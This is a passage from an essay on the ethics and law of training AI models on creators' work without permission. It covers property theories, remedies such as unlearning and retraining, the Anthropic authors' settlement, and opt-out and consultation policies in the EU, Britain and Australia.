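| **Common inheritance** | No support | Good for groups that share their work | Opposed: fences off shared knowledge | Weak: leaves out heirs who wrote nothing | Best fit, but the heirs are worldwide |

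## Whether models built without permission are legitimate

Licenses, taxes and dividends can change what developers pay from now on, but developers already hold models trained on work they never asked to use. A model is legitimate if its developer is entitled to hold and use it. People who call a model illegitimate may mean that its developer owes creators something or that nobody should use it. These are different complaints, because a developer can owe creators a great deal for a model and still be entitled to use it.

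Suppose a company builds a hospital and cheats the bricklayers of their wages. The company owes them the money, but patients do nothing wrong by using the hospital. By contrast, a museum with a stolen painting can put things right only by giving it back.

In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, without asking her, and laboratories around the world still grow them. Her family wanted compensation and a say in how scientists used the cells, but hardly anyone concluded that researchers should throw them away. In 2013, the US National Institutes of Health gave family members seats on the panel that reviews requests for the cells' genetic data, and in 2023 a biotechnology company settled the family's lawsuit.

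### No title from a taking

Under Nozick's theory of property, people justly own what they fairly acquired when no one owned it, or what its rightful owner sold or gave to them. Someone who innocently buys a stolen car doesn't own it, because it didn't come from its rightful owner. Nozick added a principle of rectification for past injustice, under which we estimate what would have happened without the injustice and then move people's holdings toward that outcome.

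If a developer hadn't pirated a novelist's book, it might have paid her for a license, bought a copy or used other novels instead. In each case it would now have almost the same model, because one book makes almost no difference. So even under Nozick's principle, she is owed money, not the deletion of the model.

Creators as a group have a better argument, since most of today's models wouldn't exist if everyone had refused. But few of the writers and artists interviewed about AI wanted to forbid training altogether. If developers had asked, they would probably have paid more, gathered less data and finished later. Nobody knows how much later, and Nozick admitted that he had no full theory of such cases. As a rule of thumb, he suggested helping whichever group is worst off, because its members are the most likely victims of past injustice. In AI training, that would mean helping struggling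 illustrators before famous novelists.

The strict view also assumes that the developer still has something belonging to the creators. A stolen car is still the same car, but grapes turned into wine are no longer grapes. Roman lawyers disagreed about who owned wine made from another person's grapes, and in the sixth century the emperor Justinian settled on a compromise. If the product could be turned back into its material, as a silver cup can be melted down, it belonged to the owner of the material. Otherwise the maker kept it, though he could still owe for what he had used.

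A Michigan court reached a similar result in 1871, in *Wetherbee v. Green*. A man had cut timber worth $25 on someone else's land and made it into barrel hoops worth nearly $700. The court held that if he honestly believed he had permission, he could keep the hoops but had to pay for the timber.

Weights are more like wine than like a silver cup, because nobody can turn them back into the novels and photographs used to train them, apart from memorized passages. The Michigan court's condition about honesty also matters. A developer that copied public web pages in 2019 could have believed that search engines had made this normal, but one that used a site it knew was a pirate library has no such excuse. Even in the second case, though, it would be hard to hand over the weights. A landowner can carry away barrel hoops, but authors who jointly received a model would also get the engineers' work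 and the writing of millions of other people.

### Wrongs that circumstances overtake

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that an injustice can end even if nobody undoes it. He was writing about land that colonists took from Indigenous peoples. He imagined several groups on a dry plain, each with its own water hole. One group wrongfully starts using another's. Then a drought dries up every hole but that one. The owners would now have to share their water even if nobody had trespassed, so the intruders now have a right to some of it, although they had none when they arrived. Waldron thought something similar might be true of much colonized land, because large populations now depend on it.

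Many people now depend on AI models. A blind man may use one to read his mail, and a shopkeeper may use one to write to suppliers in a language she doesn't speak. These users took nothing from anyone, and shutting down every model trained without permission would hurt them. This is a serious argument against deletion, but a weaker one against closing a single chatbot, since most of its users could switch to a rival the same day.

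This argument does much less to excuse the developer. After the drought, the intruders may drink, but they can't fence off the water hole and charge for it. Similarly, if people's need for AI changes anything, it gives them a claim to keep using the models, but doesn't entitle the developer to keep all the profits. Waldron also thought that claims to land can fade as generations build their lives without it. That argument is weaker here because most of the novelists and illustrators whose work trained these models are still alive, and many objected as soon as they found out.

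Waldron considered the objection that his view would encourage thieves to hang on to what they had taken. He answered that time alone doesn't turn theft into ownership, and that circumstances must change in a way that would justify the new arrangement even if nobody had stolen anything. That reply is less reassuring for AI, because developers created much of the public's dependence on chatbots by giving them away. The public's need for useful models might justify training without each creator's consent, but not without payment.

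### Fixing a model afterwards

Developers often respond to complaints by changing how a finished model behaves. They can add a filter that blocks certain outputs, or use unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the influence of particular documents. *Position*, a 2026 paper by four researchers at the University of Tokyo, argues that neither can cure unlawful training. It generously assumes that these methods work perfectly, so that the altered model responds to every prompt exactly as it would if the developer had retrained it without the disputed work. It then gives three main reasons why the developer would still be liable:

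1. The infringement was complete when the developer saved the file. A thief who returns what he stole may get a lighter sentence, but he still committed theft.
2. The weights may themselves be copies, because they are stable files from which a machine can recover the original expression.
3. The developer keeps what it gained. It avoided the cost of licensing and got its model to market sooner, and deleting the files afterwards doesn't take away that lead.

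A developer can't undo training a model without permission, but that shows only that it still owes the creators something. A driver who runs a red light can't undo that either, yet she pays the fine and keeps driving the same car.

The argument that weights are copies conflicts with the paper's assumption that unlearning works perfectly. After perfect unlearning, no prompt could extract a novel from the model more easily than from one never trained on it. The argument does apply to a filter, which leaves the weights unchanged, but for most books the weights contain little that a filter would need to block.

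The developer's lasting gain is the best of the three reasons because it remains even after perfect unlearning. It supports making the developer give up the gain, but the developer could do that and keep the model.

All three reasons also assume that training without a license infringes copyright, which American courts haven't settled. If the training was fair use, there is no infringement to cure. The paper therefore adds arguments that don't rely on copyright. In 1996, for example, a US appeals court enforced a license that limited a database of telephone listings to consumer use, although copyright didn't protect the listings. That ruling could help the encyclopedia volunteer, who published under a license with conditions, but not a novelist whose book came without conditions.

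The paper ends with the claim that "the legitimacy of an AI system depends on the integrity of its inputs". Its arguments show only that a developer can't escape responsibility by tidying up its model. A developer that bears this responsibility might still have a right to use the model.

### What a developer can do about an existing model

Deleting the dataset is the cheapest remedy. It keeps a stolen book from being used to train the next model but leaves the current one unchanged, so the developer loses little.

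Deleting a model built without permission is sometimes right. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with its users' photos. The company had misled people about what it was doing with their faces, and nobody else lost anything important when the models were deleted. Deleting a general chatbot, however, would also destroy something that many willing contributors and users value.

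Retraining without the disputed work would keep the useful parts of the model. *Position* suggests saving frequent snapshots of the weights during training, so that a developer can return to the last one saved before the disputed source was used and continue without it. This is practical if the source was added late. But developers usually mix their sources throughout pretraining, so the last clean snapshot may be close to the beginning, and the developer would have to repeat weeks of computing. If the source was one novel, the new model would be almost identical to the old one, and the novelist would get little beyond an acknowledgment that she was right.

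A court that makes a developer surrender its profits must decide which of them came from the wrong. After the film studio MGM copied parts of a play, the US Supreme Court approved an award of a fifth of the film's profits in 1940, because the actors and others had earned the rest. A similar rule for AI would give creators only the profit that came from work taken wrongly. Many AI companies have no profits to divide. *Position* would also count the licensing costs that a developer avoided, which gives an amount even when the company is losing money. But most works had no established license price.

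Paying creators afterwards is simpler, but it can make using their work without permission cheaper than licensing it. Suppose a license costs $100 and a developer that skips it has a one-in-four chance of having to pay. If it then pays only the $100, skipping the license costs $25 on average. The payment would have to exceed $400 for licensing to be cheaper.

A developer can also change how it trains future models. *Position* proposes that the law treat every work as off-limits for training unless it carries a machine-readable signal of consent, and that developers keep records auditors can check. This would not help people whose work is already in a model. But if a developer pays creators for its last model and then trains the next one the same way, it is hard to believe the developer accepts that it did anything wrong.

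### The Bartz settlement

The $1.5 billion settlement between authors and Anthropic covers pirated books from two collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, defends the deal, explains how they listed the books, and divides the payment into four installments.

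Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors on July 20, 2026. She rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books in the settlement, ABC News reported. The authors' lawyers will get roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

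The settlement's administrator planned to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of November 23 (Anthropic Copyright Settlement website). The money began arriving that week, at $2,203.56 a book for nearly 450,000 books, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026). A novelist and her publisher each get half unless they agree otherwise, so her first payment would be about $1,100. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026).

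Some authors have found it hard to collect from the settlement. Textbook contracts vary so much that it sets no standard split between author and publisher, so authors have to state what share they think they are owed. The head of a textbook authors' association asked the court to recognize that this burdens authors more than publishers, who have greater resources (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*).

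Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them within 30 days of final judgment, unless it is legally required to keep them longer. It doesn't have to delete or retrain any model. One objector, Hale, wanted the judge to order the AI deleted. Another, Robert Sappington, complained that the deal would stop authors from suing over the continued use of models already trained on their books. The lawyers replied to both that, according to Anthropic, none of its commercially released language models was trained on any part of the two pirate collections.

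ABC News nevertheless said Anthropic had used pirated books to train its chatbot, Claude. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the piracy in this case doesn't taint its public models, because they weren't trained on the stolen books. The statement doesn't cover unreleased models.

In the settlement, the authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed books, including scanning and training on them. According to the notice that the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved, the settlement is not a license to train. Authors can still sue over anything a model generates and anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. The settlement also leaves in place Judge Alsup's ruling that training on purchased books was fair use, so it doesn't require Anthropic to change that practice.

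The settlement also left out most of the about seven million works Anthropic downloaded. Its list covers roughly 7% of that number. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the judge to drop that condition. Their authors can still sue, but they won't share in the $1.5 billion. The condition makes legal sense, because US law generally offers fixed damages only for registered works, but it is morally arbitrary, because the company took books whether or not they were registered.

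Whether $3,000 a book is enough depends on whether the aim is compensation or deterrence. Alsup pointed out that Anthropic could have bought secondhand copies, so a jury might have valued each book at as little as $1. Compared with $20 for a new copy, $3,000 is a strong deterrent, because pirating books would save money only if the chance of being caught were below one in 150.

Some objectors argued that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small, compared with what Anthropic had gained, to deter such a rich company. It is less than 2% of the company's $81.3 billion share offering. But that comparison is fair only if the pirated books helped create the company's value. If no released model was trained on them, they contributed much less than the objectors assumed.

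Another objector, Dale Carson, thought serious books should earn more than fiction and humor. The lawyers replied that Anthropic had downloaded millions of files at a time without regard to any one book's value. Equal payments make sense as compensation for that taking, but less sense as a reward for what each book contributed to a model.

### How the theories judge existing models

If labor makes a novelist the owner of her book, the developer wrongs her for as long as it keeps a pirated copy. It can end that wrong by destroying the copy and paying her. This labor theory of property gives her little claim against the model's weights, which mostly contain things she never owned.

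A developer that trained a model on a writer's book without asking wronged her as its author, and money alone doesn't repair that. The developer can no longer ask in advance, but it can apologize and let her decide whether the next model is trained on her book. It should also stop the present model from reciting her chapters.

People who base creators' claims on desert will think the developer owes them a debt, which it can settle by paying late. On the incentive view, penalties for past piracy help deter others, but deleting a useful model would punish the public along with the company. If knowledge is a common inheritance, developers should make the overdue payments for using it, but deleting their models would not benefit the people who share that inheritance.

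None of these theories normally requires people to stop using a model. A developer that can pay but refuses is in a worse position. A car dealer may take back a car from a buyer who stops making payments, even though the car wasn't stolen. Similarly, a court or government could reasonably suspend a developer's right to sell a model until it pays what it owes, with enough notice for users to find another model.

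The volunteer's claim is the easiest to satisfy after the model is built, because a chatbot can start crediting his encyclopedia at any time. The annotator agreed to the training, so he is owed back wages at most, unless his employer deceived him about its purpose.

The casual poster has the strongest case against a model itself. If an image generator can still produce recognizable pictures of her children, each picture wrongs them again. The developer should remove that ability through unlearning or, if that fails, retraining. If neither works, it should stop offering the model, however many people use it.

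## Whether democratic consent can replace creators' consent

An elected parliament could pass a law that lets developers train on any published work without its creator's consent. The European Union has a similar law with an exception for people who object, and Britain and Australia have considered their own versions.

Democratic authorization concerns whether a society develops AI, how fast, and on what terms, while a creator's permission concerns what a developer does with her work. A city council may vote to build a hospital, but its surgeons still need each patient's permission to operate. Similarly, a public vote for AI would not mean that any novelist had agreed to the use of her work. The public could also still object to AI's effects on jobs or elections even if every living novelist had signed a license.

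Legislatures sometimes override a person's refusal, as when they make people serve on juries or sell land for roads. Whether they may also override a creator's refusal to let AI train on her work depends on what that refusal protects.

### What a majority may decide

Even if creators own their works by natural right, a vote might still be able to open those works to developers. Locke wrote that a government can't take any part of a man's property without his consent, but he held that a taxpayer gives "his own consent, i.e. the consent of the majority" through elected representatives. He was writing about taxes, though, which everyone pays in proportion to what they have. A law opening books to developers would take something from a small group and benefit nearly everyone else.

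Nozick rejected the idea that a majority can consent for someone. He imagined a slave whose master lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what the man must do, and eventually lets him vote too. Nozick asked at what point the man stopped being a slave. The comparison is far too strong for a copyright exception, but it shows that a novelist who votes against the exception and loses hasn't given permission, even though she had a say.

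Constitutions often limit how a legislature can take property, but these limits usually entitle the owner to payment without letting her refuse. Australia's constitution lets the federal parliament acquire property only "on just terms". Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reported that a former head of the country's competition regulator had warned of a constitutional challenge to the government's plans.

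The theory that creators deserve a return for their work doesn't give them a veto, so on that theory a legislature may permit training if creators are fairly paid. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* defends a scheme along these lines. It notes that Australia adapted its copyright law to the photocopier and the internet while securing a return for creators, and predicts that a national scheme would pay more creators, and pay more in total, than private deals would. If that prediction is right, it is a good reason for such a law. But a vote can't change what someone deserves. If a parliament set the price at zero, developers would have no legal duty to pay, but they might still owe creators something.

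The bond between an author and her work is harder to override by vote. Lawmakers already limit an author's control, for example by letting critics quote her book against her wishes, and they may have good enough reasons to allow training on published novels too. That would mean developers don't need her permission, which is different from lawmakers giving permission for her. A majority, however large, has no comparable public reason to open a stranger's family album.

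On the incentive view, copyright is a tool for lawmakers, so the whole matter is theirs to decide. But they should consider whether novelists will stop writing, which a vote on what people want can't establish.

If knowledge is a common inheritance, a novelist who refuses consent is one heir among billions and can't stop the others from using it. But a national parliament can't speak for all the heirs either. If three sisters inherit a house and one lets it without asking the others, the tenant still needs the other two sisters' permission.

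### Who should have a say

People might claim a say over a model because they contributed to it, are affected by it, or are citizens of the country that regulates it, and each of these grounds applies to a different group of people.

Contributors often get a say in what they make together. The musicians of the Berlin Philharmonic elect their chief conductor, and Wikipedia's editors write its rules. Wikipedia's volunteers therefore have a good claim to help decide the terms on which developers use the encyclopedia. But contribution is a poor basis for a say over AI in general. If people got votes in proportion to how much of the training text they wrote, those who write in English would have nearly all of them. The Olmo 3 team dropped pages in other languages, so a nurse who writes only in Amharic would have no vote, even if her hospital later used the model to decide which patients to see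 first.

The nurse has a claim to a say if being affected by the decision is enough. Many democratic theorists think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but Nozick gave a counterexample. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. A claim to a say is more plausible when people can't escape the decision. An applicant rejected by one bank can try another, unless every bank relies on the same model.

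This stronger version gives a say to both a novelist who is losing her livelihood and the casual poster's friend who never goes online, whether or not either of them wrote any training data. Creators who want a say over AI as a whole usually have the same claim as everyone else who has to live with it.

Citizenship gives people an equal say through existing institutions, but it leaves out most of the world. Furendal notes that nationalizing Silicon Valley's giants might empower Americans but still leave the vast majority of people with no influence. The annotator in Nairobi is the most awkward case because he helped build the model and it may affect his work, but he can't vote in any election that decides much about the company. His best claim is to a say inside the firm, which doesn't depend on his citizenship.

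People in countries that host no developer still have some power, because their governments can set conditions on what companies sell there. The European Union does this, although most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A poor country with few paying customers has much less leverage, since a company can leave. National votes also don't control training abroad, so a vote in London can't stop a company in California from training on British novels. Developers often train their models in the countries with the most flexible copyright laws, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges.

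### Public control and its critics

Furendal doesn't think it is enough that voters influence AI by electing governments that regulate it, because company executives make the main decisions and voters never authorized them to. He thinks legitimacy would require representation and accountability even if executives happened to want what the public wants. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must be justified in governing businesses too.

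Dahl's analogy is disputable, because leaving a company is usually much easier than leaving a country. Dahl also wanted the people who work in a firm to govern it. That would help the annotator if the developer counted him as a worker, but it would not help the novelist.

Furendal's argument about power is more persuasive. Companies that can take their investment elsewhere make some laws so costly that politicians never propose them. Redistributing the profits doesn't solve this, and the companies may be strong enough to undermine regulation. Furendal concludes that the public needs representatives where the companies make decisions, for example on their boards. He grants that a small political elite could abuse public ownership if the state weren't democratic.

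In *Position: The Right to AI*, a 2025 paper, Rashid Mushkani and three colleagues in Montreal argue that everyone AI affects is entitled to help decide what it is for and which risks are acceptable. They take their idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued in 1968 that residents should shape their cities and not leave them to planners. They think AI has become infrastructure of the same kind. They adapt a ladder that Sherry Arnstein drew in 1969 to rank public participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Their version puts merely using a chatbot on the lowest rung and giving feedback that a company listens to on the next. To move people higher, they suggest local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage cooperatively.

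Mushkani and his colleagues argue for shared control of data partly because people produce it together and so should own it together. This should worry creators who refuse consent, because a council that owned the data could vote to release a casual poster's pictures of her children. She would no longer face a company that never asked her, but her neighbors could outvote her. Mushkani and his colleagues want to reconcile shared control with intellectual property, but they would need to say which works a council may not control.

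The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes this whole approach in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023). He thinks the demand for more participation rests on weak grounds, because AI mostly doesn't need the kind of legitimation that political power does. He also objects that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, that the time and money it takes lead to injustices of their own, and that participants can be morally short-sighted. He doubts that more participation is the right response to the injustices people complain about, and would rather make the agencies that already carry out public decisions more democratic.

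Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, who defend democratic AI, argue in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that wide access to something isn't democracy, and that companies that equate the two leave out collective decision-making. They recall that parents in the 1950s could buy their children a laboratory kit containing uranium. They add that democracies are particularly good at avoiding very bad outcomes. Their argument is a good reply to the companies, but it hardly answers Himmelreich, who objects to the participation itself.

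Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, have a better answer to Himmelreich's point about the burden of participation. They want people to be able to challenge companies' decisions, which doesn't require everyone to attend every meeting. This requires that people can organize, that power is divided so companies don't judge their own conduct, and that the public has information companies don't control. In disputes over training, this could mean a writers' union, an independent regulator and a published list of datasets. Himmelreich might accept much of this. His claim that AI needs little legitimation is less convincing for programs that decide who gets a loan.

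### Silence as consent

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can opt out unless the copying is for scientific research. For works posted online, they should opt out in a machine-readable form.

In *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), a discussion among copyright specialists, the London lawyer Rendle says the legislators probably didn't have generative AI in mind. The EU's AI Act later resolved most of the doubt about whether the law covered it by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for recognizing opt-outs. So Europe's representatives first authorized AI training much as Stack Overflow's users did, by agreeing to broad terms before anyone knew what they would cover. A parliament can at least revisit the question, as this one did in the AI Act.

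It is still unclear how creators can refuse to have their work used for training. A photographer sued LAION for copying a picture from a photo library whose terms forbade automated programs. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but remarked that an ordinary sentence in a website's terms could count as machine-readable. The photographer appealed. Many large developers have signed a code of practice under which their crawlers obey robots.txt, but the code is vague about every other way of opting out. A notice attached to a picture may be lost when someone reposts it, and no notice removes a work from a model that already exists.

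Silence can sometimes be consent. The philosopher John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks whether anyone objects. The silent members have agreed, because they heard the question, had time to answer and could object without much trouble or loss. A large newspaper with lawyers is roughly in their position, but a casual poster isn't, because nobody asked her. Even the newspaper may not be in that position if blocking a search company's AI crawler also removes its articles from search results, which the code tries to prevent.

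The US Copyright Office found in a May 2025 draft report that opt-outs are inconsistent with the basic principle that using someone's intellectual property requires consent.

### What eleven thousand answers show

In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out rule of its own and invited anyone to comment. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports about 11,500 responses, 10,112 of them through an online form. Of the people and organizations who used the form, 88% wanted the law to require licenses in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% chose the government's proposal, and 0.5% chose a copyright exception with no opt-out.

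Anyone could respond to the consultation, and more than 3,000 people used template letters circulated by campaigning organizations. We can't infer the British public's views from the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are creators, and that 90% of the creators and 40% of everyone else support licensing. That is 41% of the town. If one creator in five answers a consultation but only one in 500 of the others does, the council receives about 600 answers, and about 74% of them favor licensing.

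A consultation like Britain's is still useful. It brings out objections that officials hadn't thought of, such as the complaint from some AI developers that the opt-out plan would be stricter than other countries' rules. It also shows that thousands of creators refuse to let silence count as agreement. If developers owe creators a request for permission, these answers matter more than a poll of the general public, because they come from the people developers should have asked. But respondents can't grant permission for anyone else, so even if 88% had welcomed the exception, the remaining creators would not have agreed to it.

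In March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited strong opposition, a lack of consensus and weak evidence about what any reform would do, and promised to gather more evidence. In a petition, *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan then asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The petition gained more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a reply. In August ministers answered that they needed to do more work before settling on a long-term approach.

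By October it wasn't clear which minister was responsible. In a letter titled *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked who it was and when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on AI copies of people's voices and faces. Developers can go on training in other countries while Britain decides, so the delay itself affects British creators.

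### Polls and assemblies

A poll of a representative sample avoids the bias that arises when people choose whether to respond. In a 2023 poll for UK Music, which represents the British music industry, about four in five adults thought the law should prevent the use of an artist's music to train AI without the artist's knowledge or permission. That suggests the public shares much of the creators' view. But the question did not mention cost, and people might answer differently if they expected licensing to make chatbots more expensive.

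Members of a citizens' assembly, who are chosen by lot, have time to consider such costs. They hear from experts and debate one another before making recommendations. In 2024, Belgium convened an assembly of 60 residents on AI in general. An assembly on training could discuss whether paying creators is enough or whether developers also need their permission. But 60 people drawn at random would probably include no novelist, and Cohen and Suzor warn that a majority may not recognize a threat to a small group.

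They are also skeptical of assemblies that companies run themselves, in which the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for its chatbot, and Meta has tried assemblies too. Anthropic's participants voted on how the chatbot should behave, so their votes couldn't authorize the training that had produced it.

### Voters with money at stake

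Australia shows how money can affect a decision like this before the public receives any of it. The government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. *Australia's AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI companies including Anthropic offered billions of dollars in data centers in the hope of getting one. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that they had also proposed a fund for creators. That month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that artists should control the use and price of their work and that anything less was "theft", a statement the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) later quoted to him.

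By September the Australian government was considering whether to allow AI training on local content (Information Age, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, 2026). Leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs like those Britain had dropped (International Business Times UK, *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*, 2026). Creators abroad also objected. All 23 member organizations of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, signed a joint letter to the Australian government (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). The News/Media Alliance (2026) joined another letter on behalf of copyright owners around the world, most of whom have no vote in Australia. In December a parliamentary committee backed payment for creators. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, distinguishes paying creators from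 asking their permission and thinks the hard question remains unanswered.

None of this proves that the companies' offer changed any minister's mind, and weighing jobs and investment is part of governing. But it fits Furendal's account of power, because a company that can build its data centers in another country is negotiating with a parliament more than obeying it.

An AI dividend would give every voter a similar interest. Courts take even small conflicts of interest seriously. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by an Ohio mayor who judged liquor cases and was paid for them only when he convicted, in that case $12. But voters aren't judges, and few people think pensioners should lose their vote on pensions. The sums would also be modest. If the fund that Senator Sanders proposes paid each American $1,000 a year, and a law protecting creators cut AI profits by 4%, each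 person would lose about $40 a year. Many people would accept that for a cause they believed in.

Every voter would lose the $40, but few voters are illustrators. A majority can reasonably decide how much of its own money to give up, but it is a much less trustworthy judge of whether a minority's refusal should count when ignoring that refusal would raise everyone else's income.

A fund's design can reduce this conflict. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund that began with oil money but now holds many kinds of investments, so a new limit on drilling would barely change the next check. Sanders's fund could never sell its AI shares, so it would tie the public's income to the companies the public is supposed to judge. Lawmakers could also settle creators' rights before paying the first dividend, so that voters who wanted larger checks would have to take away a right creators already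 had.
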